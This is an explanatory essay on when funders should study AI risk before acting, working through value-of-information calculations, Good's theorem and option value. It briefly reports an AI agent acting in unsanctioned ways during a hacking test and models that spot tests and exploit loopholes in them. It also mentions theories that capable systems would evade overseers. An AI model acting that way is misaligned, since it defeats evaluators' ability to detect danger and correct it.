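# When reducing uncertainty about AI risk should come before acting on it

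## What is the choice between studying AI risk and reducing it?

Some people who work on the risks of advanced AI try to find out how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, while others try to make one less likely, or less harmful if it happens. Both kinds of work draw on the same money, political attention and small pool of specialists. A government or charitable funder with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how much to spend on each.

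The British government made one version of this choice on 24 October 2026, when it set out around £600 million of funding, largely for defence against health and security threats from AI (Reuters, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026). According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), an additional £120 million will go to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests AI systems and studies their risks. More will go to defences: £165 million for a biosecurity programme, £60 million for a "cyber shield" that will use AI to protect computer networks, and £70 million for a centre that will search critical infrastructure for weak points. The Treasury could have nearly doubled the combined £130 million for the shield and the centre by giving them AISI's £120 million. Whether it should have done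 so depends on what the extra testing can reveal, and on whether ministers would spend the rest of the money differently as a result.

An estimate of catastrophic risk gives the probability of a named event within a set period, for example a 2 per cent chance by 2040. A motor insurer can calculate such a probability from past accidents, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes, so the estimate has to rest on reasoned judgement. The term "catastrophe" is less precise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the safety plans of the AI company Google DeepMind, uses "severe harm" for an incident grave enough to do significant harm to humanity. A fatal self-driving car crash falls short, since human drivers cause fatal crashes all the time, while the permanent destruction of humanity qualifies. The paper leaves it to society to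 decide where the line falls between these two.

### Three kinds of work

People often file three different activities under the single heading of AI safety: risk research, safety research and direct measures.

Risk research aims to find out how large a danger is. Forecasters make numerical predictions about future events. Threat modellers trace the steps an attacker could take to cause harm with an AI system. Testers measure what a system can do. AISI, for instance, had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attack simulated company networks. It concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, which made them easier targets than many real ones.

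A capability test alone does not give an estimate of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk as the likelihood of an event combined with the severity of its outcome, and treats a capability score as one input. The score leaves out who would attack, which targets they would choose and how the harm would follow. A funder can therefore pay for a great deal of testing and still not know how likely the harm is.

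Safety research looks for ways to build or run AI systems so that they do less damage. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to act as its developers and users intend. AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a fund backed by governments, companies and charities, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 alignment projects in its first round. Shah and colleagues describe amplified oversight, a line of work for cases where a system's answers have become too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two copies of the model try to point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human judge decides with the help of both. If the method works, it makes future systems safer whether or not anyone has learned how dangerous they would otherwise have been.

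Direct measures apply to AI systems and society as they are now. A developer can restrict a model to vetted customers, guard it against theft, watch for misuse or train it to refuse dangerous requests. A government can pass rules, pay for medical countermeasures or slow AI development.

Mitigation means anything that lowers the chance or the harm of a bad outcome. It includes both direct measures and safety research, though safety research helps only once a developer uses its results. Risk research is a different kind of work. A forecast protects people only if it changes what someone does, whereas a vaccine protects even people who never knew the odds of an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, makes a similar distinction, with one chapter on risk assessment and another on building trustworthy systems.

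Still, much work both studies risk and reduces it. AISI's tests are risk research, but they also help companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). Safety research can also produce evidence about how large a danger is. In what Shah and colleagues call an alignment stress test, one team tries to break an assumption that a safety plan depends on. The result shows how far developers can rely on the plan and helps researchers judge how likely such a plan is to fail.

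Limited release is the clearest example of a direct measure that also produces evidence about risk. A developer that offers a new model to a small group before releasing it to everyone limits the harm the model can do in the meantime. If the developer also monitors use, collects incident reports and pays outsiders to find faults, it learns how the model behaves in actual use. Some rules can also both reduce risk and produce evidence. In the debate over how much evidence regulation needs, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that regulators should begin with rules that uncover evidence about risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise treats well-made policy as a way to speed up the science.

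Studying AI risk can also create hazards. An AI agent behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of AISI's routine hacking tests. AISI published a report on the incident, and in October 2026 it described how it had tightened the security of its testing.

Some work both studies a risk and reduces it, which makes the choice less stark but does not remove it. Stockpiling medical countermeasures provides almost no information about how likely an attack is, and surveying forecasters does not stop one. The two aims also compete for money within a single organisation. AISI lists funding of £66 million a year, which it uses both to test AI systems and to look for solutions, so its managers face the same choice as the Treasury on a smaller scale.

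### The evidence dilemma

Choosing between studying AI risk and reducing it is hard because decisions usually fall due before the evidence arrives. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the group of 96 experts behind the report, which governments had requested after a 2023 summit on AI safety.

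AI systems can gain new abilities within months, but evidence about their effects takes longer to collect. If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. Waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible, for instance if AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case against haste than the previous edition did: early measures may do harm, and poor ones may become entrenched.

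A useless measure that lapses after a year wastes a year's budget, but one that becomes entrenched keeps costing money and may take the place of something better. Shah and colleagues cite airline regulation as a warning, because deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

Waiting can have lasting consequences too, because some steps are irreversible, meaning that they are impossible or very hard to undo. The standard example in AI is the release of an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If researchers discover a month later that the model helps people make a pathogen, they can warn the public but cannot withdraw the model.

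The dilemma is especially hard to escape with loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Bengio wrote in 2025 that researchers needed more studies of what current systems can do and how quickly those abilities grow, as well as a threat analysis to clarify which abilities a system would need to escape control. They also needed more observations of misalignment (a system's tendency to act against human intentions) in existing systems, and more work on whether alignment becomes easier or harder as systems improve.

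The mathematical models also needed to be more realistic. Some suggest that a capable system with the wrong goals would tend to evade its overseers, whatever those goals were, because an overseer might interfere. But some key models assume, for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training, which is not true of real training. Bengio added that evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable, since a company has a financial interest in the results of tests on its own products.

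A year later, Bengio and colleagues still listed detailed threat modelling among the gaps. They had more experimental evidence, some of which showed that models now more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Researchers had learned more about AI systems over the year, but they also had reason to put less trust in tests, their main instrument.

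Decision theorists use the term deep uncertainty for situations where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of events, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A roulette player faces ordinary uncertainty, because the result is unknown but everyone accepts the same odds. Loss of control over AI has no agreed model, and experts rate its likelihood anywhere from implausible to likely. They also disagree about the value of the outcome. Bengio noted that some AI researchers believe humanity ought to cede control to superior AI systems. Research alone will not settle that disagreement about what people should want. It can reduce ignorance about how the systems work, though Touzet and colleagues expect much of that ignorance to last as long as developers keep building AI by present methods.

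### Why speed matters

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision, write software, and find and exploit flaws in real computer systems. The gain from one model to the next can be large. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the success rate on hard hacking challenges rose from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for its GPT-6 Astra.

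That pace shortens the useful life of any study. AISI tracks how long a hacking task the best systems can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then outran that projection too, as Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Suppose a study takes a year. At the slower rate, the systems at the end of it can handle tasks almost three times as long as those at the start; at the faster rate, almost six times as long. (The figures cover hacking alone, and other abilities may grow at other speeds.)

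Open-weight models leave even less time for study. In AISI's 2025 tests, they trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the more recent lag at about four months, which AISI regards as time for defenders to prepare. AISI also cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps. If they do, a six-month study of a new ability could end after the ability had appeared in open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released.

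### Learn first, act first, or do some of both

People who favour learning first would delay burdensome measures until research or experience has shown which dangers are real. Shah and colleagues describe one version, "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a technology in stages, watches for harm and then adopts stricter measures against the harms that occur. They favour this approach, with some precautions, for many of the risks of new technology, but rule it out for severe harm because the first case may already be catastrophic.

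Learning first can also mean delaying a dangerous step until we know whether it is safe. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by theoretical analysis, because a test could have caused the disaster. The danger did not grow while they calculated, but AI risk may grow while people study it if companies keep building stronger systems. A proposal to "study the problem first" can mean either pausing the dangerous work or studying the risk while that work continues.

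Acting first means putting measures in place before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies did this in 2025. The companies had no proof that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, but their tests could not rule it out, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

There are several ways to do some of both. A funder can split its budget, as the Treasury did. A developer or regulator can decide in advance which measures it will take if particular evidence of a risk appears. Shah and colleagues sort the risks, working now on those that foreseeable improvements in AI could cause and deferring more speculative ones, including the novel risks of superintelligence, until there is more evidence about the abilities involved. They think this is safe because AI abilities have tended to grow without large sudden jumps, so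 researchers should be able to see a deferred risk coming and have time to prepare.

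## How is the worth of information calculated before a decision?

A funder has to decide whether to pay for a study before knowing what it will find. It can estimate the study's worth by considering what it would do after each possible result, and how much better off those choices would leave it, on average, than deciding straight away. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), where they dealt with sampling problems, such as how many items from a batch a factory should inspect before it ships the rest. Ronald Howard brought the idea to engineers in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*.

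Health economists now use the method to choose which research to fund. Fenwick, Steuten and Knies (2020) explain in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* that whenever a health service with a fixed budget spends money on the wrong treatment, its patients end up less healthy than they could have been. Evidence that would prevent the mistake therefore has a value that analysts can quantify.

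### Learning the truth for certain

The simplest case to calculate is also the least realistic one, in which the decision maker learns the truth for certain, at no cost and in time to use it. The gain from doing so is the expected value of perfect information:

expected result of choosing after learning the truth − expected result of the best choice now

"Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When the outcomes are losses, as with catastrophes, the subtraction is reversed, so the value of the information is the expected loss of the best choice now minus the expected loss of choosing with full knowledge.

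The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that AI risk is either high or low, and that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, where a unit could be a billion pounds or any other measure of harm. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if risk is high and 0.1 per cent if it is low. A government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that risk is high. It can buy one mitigation, which costs 20 units and halves the chance of catastrophe.

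| Choice | Loss if risk is high (probability 0.3) | Loss if risk is low (probability 0.7) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | 20 + 50 = 70 | 20 + 0.5 = 20.5 | 35.35 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 1 | 30.7 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 70 | 1 | 21.7 |

If the government has to choose now, it should do nothing, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 30.7 units and mitigating has a higher one. If it could first learn whether the risk was high or low, it would mitigate only if it was high, for an expected loss of 21.7. The information is therefore worth 30.7 − 21.7 = 9.0 units.

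A quicker calculation gives the same figure. Without information the government does nothing, so learning that risk is low would not change its choice. Learning that risk is high would lead it to mitigate, which would lower its loss from 100 to 70. The chance of learning this is 0.3, so the information is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9.

*Value of Information* (2017), a statistics paper, points out that the value of perfect information is an upper bound on what any new evidence can be worth. This bound is useful even though nobody ever gets perfect information. If someone offers the government a research programme on the level of AI risk for 12 units, which is above the bound, it can refuse without assessing the proposal further, at least for this one decision.

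The value of information depends heavily on the probability the government initially assigns to high risk. Mitigation brings a net gain of 30 units if risk is high and a net loss of 19.5 if risk is low, so its expected benefit is positive once the probability of high risk exceeds 19.5 ÷ 49.5, or about 0.39. Information is worth the most, 11.8 units, at that threshold. It is worth only 1.5 units to a government that puts the probability at 0.05, and about 2 to one that puts it at 0.9, since each would probably learn that its initial view was right. A government at 0.5 is the most uncertain about the risk, but it would gain slightly less (9.75) than one at 0.39 because it is further from the point where it would change its decision.

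### What an imperfect study is worth

The *expected value of sample information* is the reduction in loss that a decision maker can expect from a particular study, given its design and likely errors.

Suppose the government can commission a study that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether the risk is high or low. The calculation has three steps.

1. Work out how likely each result is. The study will report high risk with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and low risk with probability 0.62.
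2. Update the probability of "high" after each result, using Bayes's rule. After a report of high risk it rises from 0.3 to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63. After a report of low risk it falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.10.
3. Find the best choice after each result, and average the losses. At 0.63 the government should mitigate, with an expected loss of 51.8. At 0.10 it should do nothing, with an expected loss of 10.6. The weighted average is 26.2.

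Without the study the expected loss was 30.7, so the study is worth about 4.5 units. It is right four times out of five, but is worth only half as much as perfect information because of the errors it can cause. There is a 14 per cent chance that the government will pay for mitigation it does not need, and a 6 per cent chance that it will be falsely reassured and do nothing when risk is high.

A decision usually involves more than one unknown, and a funder may want to know which to study. *Value of Information* defines the expected value of *partial* perfect information as the gain from learning one unknown exactly while the others stay uncertain. Suppose that, as far as the government knows, its mitigation is equally likely to remove the danger completely or do nothing, so that it still halves the danger on average. Learning whether the mitigation works would then be worth 5.35 units, and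 learning the level of risk would still be worth 9.0. Learning both would be worth 12.0, which is less than the sum of the two values, because learning either one reduces the value of learning the other. On these numbers the funder should study the risk first, but a different mitigation could easily reverse the order.

### When information is worth nothing

Now suppose that the study is right only 60 per cent of the time. A report of high risk would raise the probability of "high" from 0.3 to 0.391, and a report of low risk would lower it to 0.22. Mitigation is worthwhile only if the probability is at least 0.394, so the government would not mitigate, whatever the study found. The study is therefore worth nothing to this decision, even though either result would change the government's estimate of the risk.

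Perfect information can be worthless too. If the mitigation cost 0.4 units, the government should buy it even when risk is low, because it would save 0.5. If it cost 60, the government should refuse it even when risk is high, because it would save only 50. In both cases, learning whether risk is high or low would not change this choice, even if the danger is a hundred times greater in one state than in the other. It could still affect other choices, such as whether to look for a cheaper mitigation.

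Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, makes a similar point in *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*. Nuclear power lowers the risk from climate change but may raise the risk of nuclear war by spreading weapons technology. Comparing the two effects would take a lot of work, which is unnecessary if saving energy and building renewables are clearly better options. Baum adds that researchers who care about catastrophic risk, himself included, often spend too much time on analysis and too little with decision makers. A study that no decision maker will use is worth nothing to the decision, just like a study that could not have changed it.

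An input can account for nearly all the uncertainty about an AI risk without affecting what anyone should do, as the level of risk does when mitigation costs 60. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends spending on the experiments with the highest value of information, which it describes as those that could most increase or decrease the uncertainty around the risk. To find them, it suggests a sensitivity analysis, which shows which input contributes most to the upper estimate of risk. This is a sensible way to improve an estimate, but it doesn't show whether a better estimate would change the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health impact modelling* notes that a standard sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time, measures something slightly different from the value of partial perfect information. To calculate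 that value, an analyst also has to write down the options and what each would cost.

### Good's theorem

In the two-state example, the value of a study falls to zero but never below it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, someone who maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good's three-page note answered the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if each probability is correct relative to the evidence behind it. Frank Ramsey had already written a version of the answer in an unpublished note from the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

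The proof rests on one inequality:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k)

Here *j* is an act and *k* is a result of the study. The term *g(j, k)* is what act *j* contributes to expected utility in the cases where the study gives result *k*. The left side is the total when the decision maker picks the best act for each result separately, and the right side is the total when they have to pick a single act for all results. The left side cannot be smaller, because someone who can choose a different act for each result can also choose the same one every time.

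With the 80 per cent study, for example, the government has four possible plans. It can mitigate whatever the result (expected loss 35.35), do nothing whatever the result (30.7), follow the study (26.2) or do the opposite of what it suggests (39.8). Without the study, the government has only the first two plans. Adding the other two cannot raise the lowest expected loss. The two sides of the inequality are equal only when a single act is best after every result, as with the 60 per cent study.

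The theorem is about expected outcomes, so an unlucky government may still do worse by gathering information. It also depends on several assumptions, some of which are easy to violate in practice.

Good's theorem applies only to free evidence. According to Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, evidence is not free if getting it takes money or time, or means missing opportunities. A study that delays a decision while the danger grows is therefore not free, and the theorem gives no reason to wait for it.

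Gathering the evidence must also leave the situation unchanged. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would spoil the novel by finding out who the villain is. Some AI research has a more serious form of this problem. A laboratory that builds a dangerous model to measure the danger has created something that a thief could steal.

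The decision maker must be certain of using the evidence well, which means updating by Bayes's rule and then choosing the best act. Skyrms describes a compulsive loser who fails this condition by drawing the right conclusion from an experiment and then picking the worst option. In a more realistic case, an agency that expects ministers to overreact to any alarming result may have good reason not to commission a study, even if it costs nothing.

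Ahmed and Salow challenge a less obvious assumption, that people can always tell exactly what evidence they have received. They imagine a clock with one hand, sixty positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. So the evidence favours "even" when the hand is on an odd number, and "odd" when it is on an even one. Suppose this person can buy two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. They should take neither before looking, but after looking they will buy the losing bet every time. Philosophers dispute whether evidence really works like this, and Ahmed and Salow argue only that the theorem is less obvious than it looks.

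Finally, Good relied on Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, which separates the acts a person can choose from the states of the world they cannot control. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in *evidential* decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world. In Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you also to take a second box with $1,000 in it. An evidential decision theorist would turn down a free look inside the closed box, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and people who do that usually find the closed one empty. Savage's theory also requires a single probability for each state, and the theorem can fail for people who have only a range of probabilities, as many do about AI.

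These exceptions do little to weaken the usual case for cheap, harmless research, but they show that "more evidence is always better" holds only under certain conditions.

### Valuing research without pricing lives

The two-state example set the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 units, and the rest of the calculation depended on that figure. Nobody has a credible figure for a real global catastrophe. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017), where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, cites published estimates of the value of preventing such a catastrophe that range from $10 billion to infinity. Governments often put a price on each life saved when they assess safety rules, but Anthony Barrett, who co-founded GCRI with Baum, thinks this may be inappropriate when the whole of civilisation is at stake. The paper's method instead values research by how much it improves the *cost-effectiveness*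 of risk reduction, which is the reduction in the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar spent.

Barrett assumes that a funder will choose whichever option has the best cost-effectiveness. Research can help it find a better one, but the research also adds to the bill. The most it should pay is the amount at which the two effects cancel out:

Rᵇ ÷ cᵇ = Rᵃ ÷ (cᵃ + w)

The letter *b* marks the best option as judged before research, and *a* marks the best option as judged after it. *R* is the expected reduction in risk, that is, the yearly probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything new minus the probability with the option in place. The cost of the option is *c*, and *w* is the most that the research can be worth. Solving for *w* gives

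w = cᵇ × (Rᵃ ÷ Rᵇ) − cᵃ

Suppose the best current option costs $100 million and would cut the yearly risk by one in a million. The funder expects research to identify an option that costs the same but would cut the risk by 1.5 in a million. Then *w* is 100 × 1.5 − 100 = 50, so the funder should pay up to $50 million for the research. At that price, it gets the same risk reduction per dollar as it would without research.

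The formula does not include the severity of the catastrophe. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, explain that severity multiplies the cost-effectiveness of every option equally, so it cancels out when a funder compares them. They add that this treats all global catastrophes as equally severe, and that severity may not cancel out if it is infinite.

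Barrett tests the method on a deliberately simple example with two measures. One is a programme to track and deflect asteroids, which would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total. The other is a year's supply of basic food for seven billion people, which would cost about $1.8 trillion. The tracking programme works only against asteroids that telescopes can see well in advance. The food would also help people survive a dark comet's impact or a nuclear war. Barrett gives each uncertain quantity a range. For instance, the yearly probability of nuclear war lies between zero and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 as the most likely value, and each measure removes between 10 and 90 per cent of the risks it works against. A computer then draws 10,000 sets of values from these ranges and compares the measures in each.

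| | Asteroids and comets only | Nuclear war included |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in yearly risk per $1 billion spent on tracking and deflection | 40 in a billion | 40 in a billion |
| Cut in yearly risk per $1 billion spent on food | 2 in a billion | 100 in a billion |
| Probability that tracking and deflection is the better buy | 0.999 | 0.2 |
| Value of perfect information | $400 million | $2 billion |

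Including nuclear war in the analysis changes the favoured measure from asteroid tracking to food. It also makes research five times as valuable, because there is now a real chance that the favoured measure is the wrong one. Barrett concludes that analysts should study catastrophic risks together, because a funder who looked only at impacts from space would have chosen asteroid tracking when food was the better option.

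The $400 million in the other column is more surprising, since research has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the choice. The figure is probably so high because the food project is so large. If food turns out to be the better buy, the funder spends $1.8 trillion on it under Barrett's rule, and even a modest gain in efficiency on that sum is worth a great deal. The research would be worth much less to a funder with $10 billion, who could not make the switch.

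Barrett also writes that research can be worth paying for even when the funder expects the same option to be best afterwards, as long as the research is cheap and removes enough uncertainty. This claim is hard to reconcile with Good's theorem. If the option stays the same, the research changes neither the option's cost nor, on average, its expected effect. The formula then reduces to *c* − *c*, so the research is worth nothing to the choice.

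Barrett's method gives research no value in the two-state example, where the only options are to mitigate or to do nothing. Doing nothing reduces no risk, so its cost-effectiveness is zero, and mitigation beats it whether the risk is high or low. Research can therefore never change the choice, although the ordinary calculation valued it at 9.0 units. A government can conclude that the money is better left unspent only if it estimates how bad a catastrophe would be, which is the number Barrett set out to avoid. The method suits a charity that has already decided to spend its money on catastrophic risks and wants to know which measure to buy, but it does not help a finance ministry decide whether to buy any.

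Barrett acknowledges other limits. The figures are for perfect information, which real research will not provide, and the example is only illustrative. The model treats the risks as independent unless the analyst links them, and it counts an event as either a global catastrophe or nothing. For a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI, Barrett suggests that the probabilities of various scenarios may be more useful than a threshold of severity. The model also assumes, in effect, one decision maker with enough money and a single aim, but in reality many agencies, charities and companies each have a limited budget and other priorities. It holds the probability of catastrophe constant over time and ignores the timing and order of research and action, so the $2 billion does not account for what might go wrong while the funder waits for the results.

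## When does waiting to learn cost more than it saves?

In the two-state example, the government could study AI risk first and still get the full benefit of mitigation afterwards. But real studies take time, and some of the danger may come before they finish. Suppose that half of it does. Mitigation after the study still costs 20 units, but it can only halve the remaining danger, so it removes a quarter of the total risk. If risk turns out to be high, a government that waited loses 20 + 75 = 95 units, compared with 70 if it had acted at once. If risk turns out to be low, the government that waited does nothing and loses 1 unit.

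When the probability of high risk is 0.3, waiting has an expected loss of 29.2 units. That still beats acting at once (35.35) and doing nothing (30.7), but learning the truth is now worth only 1.5 units, down from 9.0. At a probability of 0.6 the order changes, because waiting has an expected loss of 57.4 and acting at once has one of 50.2. The two are equal near 0.44. The threshold depends on how much the delay weakens the mitigation:

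| Share of the risk that late mitigation removes | Probability of high risk above which acting at once is better |
|---|---|
| 50% (delay does no harm) | never |
| 40% | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.49 |
| 25% | 0.44 |
| 20% or less | 0.39 |

In the last row, late mitigation saves no more than the 20 units it costs, so the government would have no reason to buy it whatever the study found. The study therefore has no value for this decision, and the threshold is 0.39, the same as with no study.

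If late mitigation removes a quarter of the risk, the prospect of learning more rarely changes what the government should do today. Below 0.39, it would not mitigate today anyway, though the study may lead it to do so later. Above 0.44, it should mitigate at once. Between those two figures, it should wait for the study, even though it would otherwise have mitigated today.

### The value of keeping a choice open

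Economists studied this problem in the 1970s by asking whether to develop wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, pointed out that wild land can still be developed later, but development cannot be undone. If the owner will learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value.

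Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in a few lines. Let B(0, θ) be next period's benefit if the land is still wild and B(1, θ) the benefit if it is developed, where θ stands for whatever the owner does not yet know. Then

quasi-option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

The left-hand term is the average benefit when the owner learns θ before choosing. The right-hand term is the average benefit when the owner picks the option that is better on average, without learning θ. The difference is never negative, for the same reason that free evidence never lowers expected utility in Good's theorem.

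In an invented example, an owner can clear a forest for farming now or keep it for another period. Farming brings 60 units in each of two periods, so clearing now brings 120. The forest brings 40 now and, with equal odds, either 110 or nothing next period. An owner who expects to learn nothing would clear it next period anyway, because farming (60) beats the forest's average (55). Keeping it now would bring only 100, so this owner should clear it now. An owner who will know the forest's value before next period can keep it if it is worth 110 and clear it if it is worth nothing, for an average of 85 in that period. Keeping it now brings an average of 125, so this owner should keep it. The quasi-option value is the gain in next period's average from learning, 85 − 60 = 25.

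The quasi-option value counts in favor of keeping the forest, but other considerations can outweigh it. If clearing brought 10 units more in the first period, the owner should clear at once, even though the quasi-option value would still be 25.

Writers use the term in more than one way. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the gain over the best choice available without learning, which in the forest example is 125 − 120 = 5. Fisher argued that the 1974 concept is equivalent to finance theorists' measure of the option to postpone an investment, but in this example the first is 25 and the second is 5. His proof cancels terms that are equal only if the owner would keep the forest with or without learning. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats the two concepts as distinct. The smaller figure is the one to compare with the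 price of a study because it measures how much better off the owner ends up.

Evidence on the size of quasi-option value is thin. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered considerably less than correctly estimating ordinary values, such as the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

Publishing an AI model's weights is like clearing the forest, because it can't be undone. Holding them back for six months has a high quasi-option value if those months are likely to reveal something that would change the decision, and zero if they are not.

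### Irreversibility on both sides

In the forest example only one choice is permanent, but often both have permanent effects. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes this tension for pollution that builds up over time. A government may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, but it may also want to spend less on pollution controls in case they prove unnecessary and it cannot get the money back.

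AI policy has the same tension. A stolen or published model stays in circulation, and a government cannot recover money it has spent on unneeded safeguards. The harm from forgoing a technology can be permanent too. Lifting a ban on AI tools for drug discovery after five years would not help the patients who died in the meantime for lack of a drug.

The two-state example shows how much the permanence of spending matters. So far, the government could not recover the 20 units it spent on mitigation. Suppose instead that it can cancel the mitigation and recover 10 units if it learns that risk is low. Starting at once then leads to a loss of 70 if risk is high and 10.75 if it is low. If the probability of high risk is 0.3, the expected loss is 28.5, compared with 29.2 for waiting. The evidence and the danger are the same as before, but the government should now start at once because it can recover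 part of its spending if risk turns out to be low.

### More of an irreversible activity, or less

Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that someone who expects to learn more should not always commit to less now. He considers a person who makes a choice *x*₁, receives a signal about the state of the world, and then makes another choice, *x*₂. He compares two cases that differ only in how informative the signal will be, and asks in which of them *x*₁ should be larger.

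The answer depends on a function J(*x*₁, ξ), the best result the person can expect after choosing *x*₁ if the signal leaves them with beliefs ξ. Specifically, it depends on how the slope of J, the gain from a little more *x*₁, varies with beliefs. A more informative signal will move beliefs further from where they are now, in one direction or another. If the slope is a convex function of beliefs, this wider scatter raises its average, so the best *x*₁ is at least as high as before. If the slope is concave, the best *x*₁ is no higher than before. If it is neither, whether the best *x*₁ rises or falls depends on the kind of information.

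One of Epstein's examples supports the natural view. A planner can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farms, so the better the information to come, the less the planner should pave now. An example about saving can go the other way. Someone divides their wealth between spending in three periods, and will receive information about the return on savings before deciding how much to save in the second. Spending is irreversible, so on the natural view they should spend less now and have more to invest once they know more. But the information will also help them invest better, so they can worry less about the future and spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on their relative risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike risks to a given share of their wealth. The prospect of information makes them save more if this number is below 1, spend more if it is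 above 1, and do neither if it is exactly 1.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defends the natural view that expecting to learn more favours keeping options open. Narain and colleagues show that several conditions other economists had treated as necessary for this effect are only sufficient, so it can hold without them. They accept that there are real exceptions but consider them somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice. Part of the dispute is over definitions, since they count any move towards the choice that leaves the most freedom later as an instance of the effect. Their models also include only one source of irreversibility, so they do not settle what to do when both the damage and the cost of preventing it are permanent.

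### Webster's two-period model

Mort Webster, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked the more basic question of when the prospect of learning affects today's choice at all. His model in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* (2000) has two periods. A government chooses emissions *x*₁ now and *x*₂ later. It does not know θ, the severity of the damage that emissions will cause. Each period has a total cost, C₁ or C₂, that includes the damage and the expense of cutting emissions.

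Webster compares a government that will know θ before it chooses *x*₂ with one that will know no more than it does now. Any difference between their best choices of *x*₁ is the effect of learning. Webster finds each best *x*₁ by working backwards, first solving for the best *x*₂ given *x*₁, then putting that answer into the total cost and solving for *x*₁.

In the simplest case the costs are

C₁ = *a x*₁ + *b*

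C₂ = *c x*₂² + *d x*₂ + *e x*₁² + *f x*₁ + *g*

where the letters *a* to *g* are numbers that depend on θ. A government that has learned θ should choose *x*₂ = −*d* ÷ 2*c*, using the true values. One that has not should use the average values, so the two governments will usually choose differently later. But both should choose the same level now:

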